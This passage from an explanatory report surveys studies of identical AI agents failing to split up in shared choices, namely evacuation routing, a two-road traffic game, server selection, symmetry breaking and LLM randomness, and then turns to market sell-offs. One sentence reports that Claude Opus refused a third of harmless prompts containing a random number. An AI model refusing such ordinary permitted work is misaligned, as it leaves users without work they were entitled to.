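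The precision that makes agents good at staging also makes a wrong map more dangerous. Suppose someone swaps two labels in the county's file, so that the 15,000 coastal cars get the last slots, from hour nine to hour 12. If every agent obeys, none of those cars is out when the surge arrives at hour eight. Without a plan, 8,000 of them would have escaped in the jammed rush.

Human disobedience offers some protection against such a mistake. The Arkansas residents who left because they smelled chemicals were ignoring official advice, but they would have been right to go if officials had drawn the line in the wrong place. Agents could have a similar exception that lets them tell users in immediate danger to leave early. The exception would have to be narrow, because smoke can drift across a whole town, and if its smell were enough to override the timetable, every copy would tell its family to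 leave at once.

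## What happens when AI agents share a warning or a discovery

Warning agents that many of them are about to crowd onto one road can make traffic worse. When Ezaki and colleagues gave this warning to groups of 50 agents playing the two-road game, the typical trip lengthened from 64 minutes to 95, because nearly every agent reacted in the same way.

The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each game lasted 60 rounds, each representing one morning's commute. The computer assigned roads at random on the first morning, and after that each agent chose for itself. Each agent's prompt included the rules, the roads it had taken and its travel times over the past five days, and a line about how much it minded slow traffic. The prompt also included an instruction to consider how the other 49 drivers might react to the same information. The agents couldn't talk to one another or see one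 another's choices.

Ezaki and colleagues compared four versions of the morning traffic broadcast and ran ten games with each. These figures leave out the first five mornings:

| Morning broadcast | Average trip (min) | Agents changing roads each morning | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71.5 | 66% | 69% |
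| A tip naming the emptier road | 64.4 | 71% | 54% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may see it and switch | 94.8 | 7% | 4% |

An equal split would have taken 60 minutes, and coin flips would have averaged 60.8.

### Switching together and staying together

With no broadcast, the agents jammed each road in turn. One game began with 21 agents on road A and 29 on road B. The next morning, 29 took road A and 21 took road B, and the trip took about 66 minutes on road A and 54 minutes on road B. That small difference was enough to make all 29 agents on road A switch, while 19 of the 21 on road B stayed, leaving 48 cars on road B and two on road A. From then on, nearly the whole group moved back and forth between the roads.

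The warning had the opposite effect. About 48 of the 50 agents took the same road each morning, while the broadcast kept naming the nearly empty one. The forecast was wrong every day because nearly every agent acted on it. Most apparently stayed where they were because they expected a rush to the empty road, and so prevented that rush.

An agent on the crowded road could have worked out that the other road was nearly empty, because the rules said that a road takes about 100 minutes when almost everyone uses it, and the agent's own trips had been taking about 95. But in groups of 20 agents that received the same warning, only 3% switched after a slow trip. Agents that did try the quiet road almost always went back the next morning, even though their trip had been fast. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten of the 50-agent games to round 100, and none of the groups escaped the crowding.

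The agents also had to give a one-sentence reason for each choice. In one game with the warning, 89% of these reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. That fits the explanation, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

When the agents had the warning, they crowded onto one road even though there was little correlation between their choices. The share on the emptier road varied from morning to morning only slightly more than it would have if each agent had independently taken that road 4% of the time. The crowding came from every agent having the same low chance of taking the emptier road. When the agents had only the tip, they split almost evenly on average, but the split varied about as much as it would if ten agents, rather than 50, had each flipped a coin.

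More detail had mixed results. Adding the previous day's travel times to the tip raised the average trip from 64 minutes to 80, because more agents followed the tip and the group began to oscillate. Adding the times to the warning lowered the average from 95 minutes to 86. Even then, only 13% of agents took the road that had been much faster the day before.

Correcting the message caused a second jam before it helped. In five games, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with plain travel times at round 31. At least 96% of the agents chose the road that had been nearly empty, and the trip took 94 to 100 minutes in that round. Travel times then fell to an average of 67 to 74 minutes in rounds 36 to 50. A county that corrected its message during a fire might get the second jam without having time for the later improvement.

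### Why it helped to warn a quarter of the agents

Ezaki and colleagues also gave the warning to some agents while the rest received the previous day's travel times. The average trip was shortest when they warned 12 of the 50:

| Agents warned, out of 50 | Average trip (min) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71.5 |
| 6 | 67.0 |
| 12 | 63.5 |
| 19 | 64.6 |
| 25 | 67.3 |
| 31 | 71.7 |
| 38 | 78.4 |
| 44 | 87.3 |
| 50 | 94.8 |

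The two messages pushed agents in opposite directions. Among agents that saw only travel times, 69.5% took the road that had been emptier, which was too many. Among warned agents only 3.8% did, which was far too few. If a fraction *x* of the group receives the warning and each agent keeps responding as before, the share on the previously emptier road is

0.695(1 − *x*) + 0.038*x* = 0.695 − 0.657*x*

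This equals one half when *x* is about 0.30. The warning is the stronger influence, so a minority of warned agents can offset everyone else.

With 12 agents warned, the formula predicts that 53.7% will take the previously emptier road. If that share stayed constant, the average trip would take 60.2 minutes. The actual average was 63.5 minutes, so the share still varied from morning to morning.

To choose what share of agents to warn, a city would need to know in advance how strongly agents respond to each message. Those responses depend on details that seem trivial. One rewording of the travel-time report raised the average trip to about 75 minutes, and another raised it to 79. The best share could therefore change whenever a company updated its model or the city edited its message.

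### Other models and settings

The warning did not have the same effect on every model. Ezaki and colleagues classified a group as frozen if the split averaged at least 75 to 25, no more than 20% of agents changed roads each morning, and the same road stayed busier for at least ten mornings in a row. Some of the settings below let the model reason, meaning that it worked through the problem before answering. Each average covers five games:

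| Model | Average trip with tip (min) | Average trip with tip and warning (min) | Games frozen with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 of 5 |
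| GPT-6 Luna, default reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 of 5 |

The Claude and Gemini groups shifted away from the recommended road without freezing, but their roads were badly unbalanced even without a warning, because only about a quarter of their agents followed the tip. Three of the five Claude groups were also less than one percentage point from counting as frozen, with slightly more than 20% of their agents changing roads each morning.

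Reasoning made the warning much less harmful for GPT-5.4 mini, but GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did worse with reasoning. At its default setting, Luna froze in all five games with the tip alone. In the one game where Ezaki and colleagues counted them, 88% of Luna's reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% of GPT-5.4 mini's with the same tip. Luna seems to have inferred the warning without being given it, so leaving the warning out of a public message may not protect a population of agents that can anticipate one another. The result also fits the argument that an extra step of reasoning can move everyone to the other road.

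The instruction to consider other drivers' reactions may have encouraged this behaviour. The agents had that instruction with both the warning and the tip, so it can't explain why GPT-5.4 mini did so much worse with the warning. But Ezaki and colleagues ran no games without the instruction, so nobody knows whether Luna would still have frozen.

The wording of the warning also mattered. With one paraphrase, GPT-5.4 mini's average trip stayed at about 95 minutes. With another, it fell to 83 minutes and no group froze. When a more emphatic version said that following the advice could backfire, nearly every agent took the same road.

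### People in the same game

People given the same warning kept the roads nearly balanced. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online and had them play 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20. Six groups saw travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. Everyone earned £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2 for shorter trips.

The average trip took 62.0 minutes with the travel times and 61.8 with the warning. A group of 20 choosing by coin flip would also average 62 minutes. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning.

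People followed the tip 51% of the time overall, but some usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it. Most kept the same tendency through both halves of the game. When the tip came with the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents followed it on fewer than a tenth of mornings. Only 11 of 120 people avoided it that consistently. Afterwards, 38 people in the warning groups said they usually took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected everyone else to switch.

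These opposing habits may have kept the roads balanced, much as they did in the route-choice experiments that Kets described. The study can't establish that, because it did not vary how much the people in a group differed. The comparison with agents is also imperfect, because the people had money at stake and their instructions didn't ask them to think about how others would react.

### When people and agents share the roads

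A further 240 people played in groups that included GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many, and the agents didn't know that any players were human. Each of the 24 groups had 20 players:

| Agents | People | People's average trip (min) | Agents' average trip (min) | Whole group's average trip (min) | How often people took the recommended road |
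|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% |
| 15 | 5 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and the people increasingly took it. With five or ten agents, there were enough people to balance the roads almost completely, but with 15 agents there were too few. If all 15 agents take one road, the five people can do no better than take the other, which makes the split 15 to 5. The crowded road then takes 20 + 80 × 0.75 = 80 minutes, the quiet one takes 40, and the average is 70. The results came close to those figures.

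The people made the traffic better for everyone, including the agents. In the groups with 15 agents, the agents' trips were about 16 minutes shorter than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, and the people's were more than 50 minutes shorter. The average trip in these mixed groups took 71 minutes, but the agents' trips were almost 37 minutes longer than the people's. If these agents had been driving real customers, the customers would have been better off choosing a road themselves. No agent in any of the 24 groups averaged less than 60 minutes, while 129 of the 240 people did.

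The people did not need to understand the agents to take advantage of them. They probably just noticed that one road was consistently fast. When asked afterwards what share of their group was automated, they guessed an average of 63% when it was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

People took time to notice, though. In groups with 15 agents, they took the recommended road 62% of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% of the time in the last ten rounds. At 62%, about three of the five people are on the quiet road and the other two are stuck with the agents. Families who evacuate from a fire once would have no repeated rounds to learn from, so they might relieve a jam of agents less than people did in this game.

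The order of recruitment weakens the evidence a little. Ezaki and colleagues filled the groups that needed the most people first, so people in groups with many agents tended to arrive later and may have differed in other ways. They also had to complete or repeat six groups on later days after technical faults and recruitment problems. Still, all eight groups with 15 agents had a more uneven split than any of the 16 groups with fewer.

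### A server that comes back

Good news can also lead agents to crowd an option. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 16 agents that each had one job to run on a server before a deadline. Server B could finish two jobs per round. Server A was down for two rounds and could then finish six per round. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which jobs it ran, and rejected agents could try again if any rounds were left.

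The shared status report was two rounds out of date, so it still showed server A as unavailable when the agents made their last two decisions. An agent had to try server A to discover that it had recovered. In one test, Ezaki and colleagues sent all the agents to server B for two rounds and then let the remaining 12 choose freely. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents never tried server A in 1,152 decisions unless their instructions explained that it might recover.

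With that explanation and a more detailed status report, 58% of the Luna agents and 99% of the Haiku agents tried server A. Of the eight jobs that could have finished in that round, the Luna groups finished 7.5 on average and the Haiku groups 6.1. The Haiku agents were better at recognizing that server A might be back, but so many of them tried it that almost every Haiku group left server B idle.

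Telling agents what others had done could also help or hurt. When both servers worked throughout, Luna agents that saw how many requests each server had received moved together. All 16 chose server A, the ten it rejected all went to server B, and the eight that B rejected all returned to A. The average job waited 1.25 rounds, compared with 0.83 when the agents couldn't see the counts. During a recovery, however, the same kind of information showed agents that a job had succeeded on server A. In one version of the test, this cut the share of Haiku jobs that missed their deadline from 74% to 20%.

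### Nine jobs and two servers

The main test began with nine jobs left and one round to run them. Each agent saw a record showing that server A had just completed a job. When their instructions explained the recovery, every Haiku agent in all 24 groups chose server A.

Server A can finish six jobs and server B can finish two, so the total depends on how the nine agents divide:

| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs A finishes | Jobs B finishes | Total |
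|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When all nine choose server A, three jobs fail. One would have failed anyway, but the other two could have run on server B. Each agent on server A has a six-in-nine chance of success, while an agent that moved to server B alone would be certain to succeed. If all nine moved, each agent's chance would drop to two in nine. The incentives are the same as in the two-road game, except that there is a hard limit instead of a gradual slowdown.

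Random choice works less well here. If each agent independently chooses server A with probability 0.74, the group finishes 7.4 jobs on average, and no other probability does better. Too many agents will sometimes choose the same server by chance, and with only nine agents and a hard limit, this significantly reduces the number of jobs finished.

The agents hadn't been told that exactly nine jobs remained. When Ezaki and colleagues gave them this number, the Haiku agents still all chose server A. Giving it to the Luna agents reduced crowding with one layout of the status report and increased it with another.

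A later comparison covered five models and added a condition in which each agent also saw its own random number. Every group could have finished eight jobs:

| Model | Jobs finished without the record | With the record | With the record and a random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
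| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

With the record, four of the models sent nearly every request to server A. The Gemini agents made a different mistake by sending about two thirds of their requests to the smaller server. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a random number, which lowered its score in the last column.

Agents can still benefit from shared information. Without the record, almost every Sol agent stayed with server B, and sharing the discovery nearly tripled the number of jobs they finished. It made little difference for Luna and Haiku in this comparison, because about half of their agents were already choosing server A. Sharing clearly did harm in a variant where the recovered server could finish only three jobs. The record raised the share of Luna agents choosing that server from 36% to 91%, and finished jobs fell from 4.7 to 3.8 out of a possible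 five.

Crowding also did no harm when there was enough room or time. With only six jobs left, all six could run on server A. With nine jobs and two rounds left, server A could finish six in the first round and three in the second. The Haiku agents chose server A every time in both cases, and as many jobs finished as possible.

### What distinct numbers changed

The random numbers helped the Sol and Gemini agents even though the agents had no instructions about what the numbers were for. Ezaki and colleagues then tested whether the agents needed to see different numbers or whether seeing any number was enough. They drew 24 numbers between 0 and 1. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one. Each number appeared nine times in each condition, so the full set of prompts was identical and only the grouping changed.

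| Model | Jobs finished with no number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The Sol agents chose server A about equally often in the two conditions with numbers, 160 times out of 216 when the group shared one and 158 times when each agent had its own. A researcher looking at one agent at a time would have seen no difference. When each agent had its own number, the agents in each group split between the servers. When the group shared a number, all nine agents chose server A in 17 of the 24 groups. In the other seven, most of them chose server B, and those groups finished only two to four jobs.

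Sol was using the number to randomize its choice of server. In an earlier test, its agents never chose server B when their number was below 0.7, and chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Such a rule makes a group unanimous if all the agents see the same number. Ezaki and colleagues had also found this when reasoning agents shared an identifier.

Haiku ignored the numbers until it had a rule for using them. Under one rule, agents with a number below 0.22 had to choose server B and the rest server A. Haiku and Sol agents followed it perfectly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because some groups had more agents with numbers below 0.22 than others.

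A looser rule gave orders only to the agents with low numbers and let the others decide. It raised the Haiku groups' average from 6.00 jobs to 7.33 but lowered the Luna groups' average from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of the Luna agents that were free to choose also went to server B. A partial instruction can therefore make results worse if the agents it leaves free respond to it too. Luna did well under the same rule in a later test that also told the agents how many jobs remained.

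### Smaller groups and weaker evidence

Mori and Johnson also found that language-model agents overloaded a shared resource, but their study is harder to interpret. They ran 43 games in which three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. The agents knew the capacity and saw the number of requests in recent rounds.

With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by coin flip, three or more would have requested the resource in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, or 31.25% of the time.

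The agents' instructions had a large effect on how often they overloaded a resource. Mori and Johnson gave some groups a shared personality and had three agents compete for a single unit. Agents that each requested it at random with probability 1/3 would overload it in 25.9% of rounds. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, contrarian agents in 70%, agents that expected recent trends to continue in 81%, and optimists in 89%.

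That baseline is rather demanding, because the agents earned points for guessing correctly whether there would be room, not for matching demand to capacity. The best shared rule for earning points overloads the resource in half of all rounds, but three of the four personalities overloaded it more often than that. This difference in goals doesn't affect the comparison between larger and smaller models, because a coin flip is the best shared rule for both goals when four agents compete for two units.

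The comparison between larger and smaller models has other weaknesses. Across the 43 games, Mori and Johnson varied the number of agents, the capacity, the models' size and personalities, and the method of adding randomness, often several at once. They didn't test whether the difference between 72.5% and 53.8% was statistically significant, and they acknowledge that factors besides model size could explain it. Many of the models were old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study is reasonable evidence that a few agents can do worse than coin-flippers, but weak evidence that more capable models make overloads more likely.

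## Why identical agents find it hard to choose differently

Two copies of a deterministic agent that receive the same input will act identically. Letting them run longer won't make them differ, because copies that start out alike and observe the same things are still alike after the first step, and therefore after every later one. The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved a general version of this in 1980 for networks of processors without names, as Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen recount in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026).

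Copies can act differently only if something differs between them. Their inputs might differ, for example when an evacuation timetable lists a separate departure time for each address. Their positions might differ, as when each agent has a number and a rule sends odd-numbered agents to road A. Or each copy might make its own random draw. In computer science, symmetry breaking is the process by which identical agents in identical positions come to act differently.

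Patil and colleagues study the simplest case, a game in which two players each choose A or B and win only if their choices differ. Deterministic copies always lose. If each copy instead picks A with probability *x*, using its own draw, their choices differ with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The best shared rule is therefore a fair coin, which wins only half the games. If the players can communicate, each can announce a random number, and the one with the lower number takes A. Agents that Patil and colleagues trained to rank themselves by random numbers won every game, while agents trained without the ranking won about half.

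Random choice works much better in a crowd than with two players, because the 50 drivers flipping coins need only a roughly even split between the two roads, while the two players need an exact one.

Copies can also get stuck when they can see each other's choices. In *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025), agents arranged in a ring each choose one of two colours and try to differ from both neighbours. If they all start with the same colour and follow the obvious rule of switching when they clash, they all switch at once and clash again. OpenAI's o3 model escaped this loop with strategies such as waiting a turn before switching, but the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano almost never did. A simple program that updated each agent's colour with a probability of 0.3 came closer to the best colouring than o3 on all three ring sizes. In a limited further test, GPT-5.1 proposed using the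 agents' different positions, so that the lowest-numbered agent would switch while the others kept their colour.

A difference in position or timing also solved an old computer science puzzle about philosophers at a round table. One fork lies between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested groups of five agents on this problem, with all five acting simultaneously. Depending on the model, 25% to 90% of groups got stuck, compared with 13% of groups that acted at random.

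Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with 90% of its groups getting stuck. None of its 20 groups got stuck when the instructions had even-numbered agents reach right first and odd-numbered agents reach left, or had agents vary how long they waited.

### Predicting a copy

Predicting what a copy will do doesn't solve the problem, just as forecasting the other drivers didn't on the two roads. If an agent in the A-or-B game predicts that its copy will pick A and therefore picks B, its copy also picks B. An agent like this can never predict its copy correctly, because both always choose the opposite of what it predicts.

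Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, found a similar problem in language models. Two copies of a Qwen model had ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. In one version, the agents had to choose different targets to collect them, and in another they had to choose the same target. Agents that predicted their partner's choice were right more than 90% of the time when they had to match, but only about 30% when they had to choose differently.

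Even with these poor predictions, the agents completed 73% of the tasks that required dividing targets, up from 41% without prediction. They had several steps to recover from a collision, and some randomness in their output to separate them.

Knowing its role doesn't help an agent unless it also knows what to do in that role. Yuan and colleagues named one agent Leader and the other Follower, but with randomness in their output switched off, the pair never completed the divided task because the names didn't specify who should take which target. When the researchers instructed each agent to first divide the targets and then take the share that matched its role, success rose to 99%.

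Telling agents that they are playing a copy of themselves has had mixed results. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models in a set of one-round games. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for an equilibrium of the game. Games that rewarded players for choosing differently were the hardest type, and several small open models scored below −0.5 on them.

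GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on the same type. Two copies choosing at random with the same probabilities should score little better than zero, so something probably distinguished them. Sinishaw and colleagues call the copies Players 1 and 2 but also say they had no player number to break the tie, so what distinguished them is unclear.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that telling agents their partner was an identical instance made it harder for them even to agree on a shared convention.

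### Why a language model is not a reliable coin

Language models usually generate text with some randomness. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. Each copy of the model gets its own draws, so copies can answer the same prompt differently. But the probabilities depend on the model's training and the wording of the prompt, and they may be far from what the situation requires.

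Temperature is the setting that makes these odds more or less even. At temperature *T*, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that a model answers with a single token, and that at temperature 1 it picks road A 90% of the time. For a very large group of copies on the two roads, temperature would have this effect:

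| Temperature | Chance of choosing road A | Average trip (min) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 98.1 |
| 1 | 90% | 85.6 |
| 2 | 75% | 70.0 |
| 4 | 63.4% | 62.9 |

A higher temperature helps here because the traffic should split evenly. If road A could carry only a third of the traffic, even odds would still overcrowd it. A higher temperature also makes nonsense tokens more likely, so the text eventually becomes incoherent. If the model reasons before it answers, most of the random draws only affect the wording of that reasoning. By the time the model reaches the answer, its choice of road may already be fixed.

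Models also fail to vary their choices enough when the prompt asks for random ones. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 1,024 separate times to choose one of four servers with equal probability. It chose server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never chose the other two. When they asked Qwen models for random digits, the models kept favouring the same digits as the temperature rose. Even at temperatures as high as 10, the digits didn't follow the right distribution, and many answers became unusable.

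Language models often fail to sample correctly from a given distribution. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions using separate requests, and ten of the models failed on every distribution. Models seem to understand the task. According to *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), they know what a fair coin is but struggle to simulate its flips.

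Reasoning can make choices less random. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and otherwise choose another. Three of the models were tested with no chance to reason before answering. Asked for equal odds, they picked the letter named first in the instruction 67%, 75% and 81% of the time. When the models could reason and the odds were unequal, all six almost always chose the letter with the higher stated probability. An agent that reasoned as these models did would almost never take the hill road if told to take it a third of the time.

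In a separate game where the best strategy was to randomize, models often worked out the right odds and then picked an option without randomizing. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Showing the models their earlier choices brought their averages closer to the requested odds but did not make their choices more independent. When Foster asked for equal odds over ten decisions, Gemma 4 chose each letter five times in all 48 sequences, mostly by alternating. Copies that began with the same letter and alternated would keep making the same choices as each other.

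### Copies and people answering the same questions

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared how well copies of an AI model and people can choose differently. They asked 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour, under three treatments. In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do. In the coordination treatment, players succeeded only if they gave the same answer as an unseen partner, and in the divergence treatment, only if they gave a different one. The experiment covered 16 models, with 50 queries for each question and treatment, and 301 people, who each took part in one treatment.

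The table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

| Treatment | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Coordination (rewarded for matching) | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Divergence (rewarded for differing) | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues use the term primary algorithmic monoculture for similarity that exists when agents have no reason to match or differ, such as the copies' 58% agreement in the picking treatment. In strategic algorithmic monoculture, agents adjust how similar they are in response to incentives. The copies did this too, matching more when rewarded for matching and less when rewarded for differing. But they started from so much similarity that, when they needed to differ, they still matched almost seven times as often as people did.

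In the divergence treatment, where copies had a reason to choose differently, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time. Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time, slightly more than when they had no such reason. None of the 16 models avoided matching as well as people did.

When Ballestero and colleagues asked the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% in the divergence treatment, where they simply tried to differ. The models therefore knew enough answers to differ more often than they did in that treatment. Their written reasoning often included the sensible strategy of naming something obscure, but copies that look for an obscure city in the same way may find the same one.

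Other changes helped less. The highest temperature reduced matching, but people were still better at choosing differently. That comparison excludes three models whose output became unintelligible at extreme settings. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered matching by only two percentage points. Giving the models the ages, occupations and other characteristics of the human participants brought their answers closer to people's, but a gap remained.

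The main data date from November 2025, so newer models may do better. People also had a $1 bonus as an incentive, while the models had only the instructions. Avoiding a match is much easier with an open-ended question than with a choice of two roads. Two players choosing at random among *n* options match with probability 1/*n*, which is about 4% for letters of the alphabet but 50% for two roads.

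### One identifier for the whole group

Some reasoning models do find a source of randomness for themselves, but it may be one that they share. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of four agents the goal of having one third of the group participate in an activity. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the group's size. If *f* is the fraction that participates, the group's loss is (*f* − 1/3)², so lower is better:

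| Agents participating | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 0.444 |

If each agent participates independently with probability 1/3, the expected loss is the variance of *f*, which is (1/3)(2/3)/4, or about 0.056. If all four agents instead follow a single draw, they all participate a third of the time, and otherwise none does. The expected loss is then (1/3)(0.444) + (2/3)(0.111), or about 0.222, four times as high. The average participation rate is one third in both cases, so, as in the server study, testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

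Each agent's prompt could include an identifier, a code of 32 characters like those that software uses to label users and records. Ezaki and colleagues varied these codes and ran 64 groups of each model under each condition:

| Identifiers | Loss, GPT-6 Sol | Loss, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Group behaviour (Sol and Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private random code for each agent | 0.04–0.05 | 0.04–0.05 | Close to independent choice |
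| One random code for the whole group | 0.21 | 0.19 | All four agents chose alike in 91% and 88% of groups |
| Different codes with the same time stamp | 0.385 | 0.368 | 95% and 93% of agents participated |

The agents seem to have used the code as a random number, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. If you read the code as a number and divide it by the largest possible value, you get a fraction between 0 and 1. Sol and Gemini usually participated when that fraction was below 1/3. Private random codes therefore worked like four independent draws, whereas a shared code gave all four agents the same draw.

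The time-stamped codes were all different, but each began with the time it was created. For a code created in 2026, the leading digits put the fraction at about 1/157, far below 1/3, so nearly every agent participated. Ezaki and colleagues created each group's codes in the same millisecond, but spacing them out would hardly have mattered, because the fraction is about 1/194 for a code from 2016 and about 1/135 for one from 2036. Checking that every agent has a unique identifier is therefore not enough to ensure that they choose differently.

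When Sol's agents received identical prompts with no identifier, 39% of groups were unanimous, close to the 33% that independent choices would have produced. Identical prompts alone therefore didn't force them to act together, because ordinary sampling still varied their choices. The shared code removed that variation. Gemini's agents never participated without an identifier.

Numbering the agents from 1 to 4 distinguished them but gave them no plan for which should participate. Sol's agents participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, depending on their number. If the instructions had said that only agent 1 should participate, the loss would have been 0.007.

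Telling the agents to choose at random didn't solve the problem either. Ezaki and colleagues added an instruction to participate with probability 1/3, independently of the other agents. Groups with a shared code still chose unanimously 61% of the time with Sol and 69% with Gemini. If the agents had chosen independently, those rates would have been 18% and 40%. With no code, Sol's agents participated only 3% of the time and Gemini's never did.

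The effect depends on the model and the prompt. GPT-6 Luna followed the codes less closely, and only 33% of its groups with a shared code were unanimous. Labeling the code as a record's identifier instead of the agent's lowered unanimity among Sol's groups to 59% and led most Gemini agents to stop participating. The experiments used groups of four agents making a single decision without tools, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a working evacuation app would behave. But they show that a harmless-looking line in a prompt can make agents' choices correlated.

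### Drawing the number outside the model

Private random numbers gave the most dependable results. Models can be very good at using a random number even when they can't reliably produce one. Ezaki and colleagues put a different number between 0 and 1 in each agent's prompt, and in all 768 answers the Sol, Gemini and Luna agents participated exactly when their number was below 1/3. In the letter-choosing task, Foster found that access to a random-number tool cut the six models' average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3.

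The random numbers that agents draw must be independent of one another, which is easy to get wrong. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to draw random digits. The models wrote sensible code, but the results were nearly the same each time, probably because the software environment started its random-number generator from the same value, or seed, on every run. Setting the seed from the clock helped, but runs that started at almost the same moment could still favour the same numbers. This is a particular danger for copies that all start work when an alert arrives.

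Agents also have to use the random numbers available to them. In the game where Foster's models did best by randomizing, the tool was optional, and Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when the payoffs were uneven. The Claude Haiku agents choosing between two servers ignored their numbers until they had a rule for using them. It is safer to supply the rule with the number, or to have ordinary code make the draw and pass the agent the result. The rule must also set odds that reflect each option's capacity. If the valley road can carry twice as much traffic as the hill road, a fair coin will send too many cars to the hill road.

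When those conditions are met, copies can spread out even with the same weights and instructions. In the town with 4,000 household agents and two equal roads, the app could give each household its own random number between 0 and 1 and send households with numbers below one half to the valley road. Every agent would have the same model, alert and rule, and each road would usually get between about 1,940 and 2,060 cars.

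## Selling at once in a financial crisis

In a financial crisis, only so many people will buy shares at close to the current price, so a wave of sales pushes the price down. The fall can give more investors a reason to sell, whereas a jam on one of the two roads gives later drivers a reason to choose the other.

### How a fall in prices feeds itself

Many investors limit their risk by selling shares once the market has fallen by a set amount. Take four equal groups of AI agents, each with its own limit. When the market's fall reaches a group's limit, that group sells and pushes the market down another three percentage points.

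Suppose four groups of agents are set to sell when the market has fallen by 5%, 7%, 9% and 11%, and bad news takes 5% off the market. The first group sells, which deepens the fall to 8% and takes it past the second group's limit. The second group's sales deepen it to 11%, so the last two groups both sell, and the market ends up 17% down. The agents' sales caused 12 points of that fall, although each agent was only protecting its client from further losses.

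The result depends on how far apart the limits are:

| Limits of the four groups | Total fall after a 5% shock | After a 6% shock | After a 10% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 7%, 9%, 11% | 17% | 18% | 22% |
| 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% | 8% | 9% | 19% |
| All at 6% | 5% | 18% | 22% |

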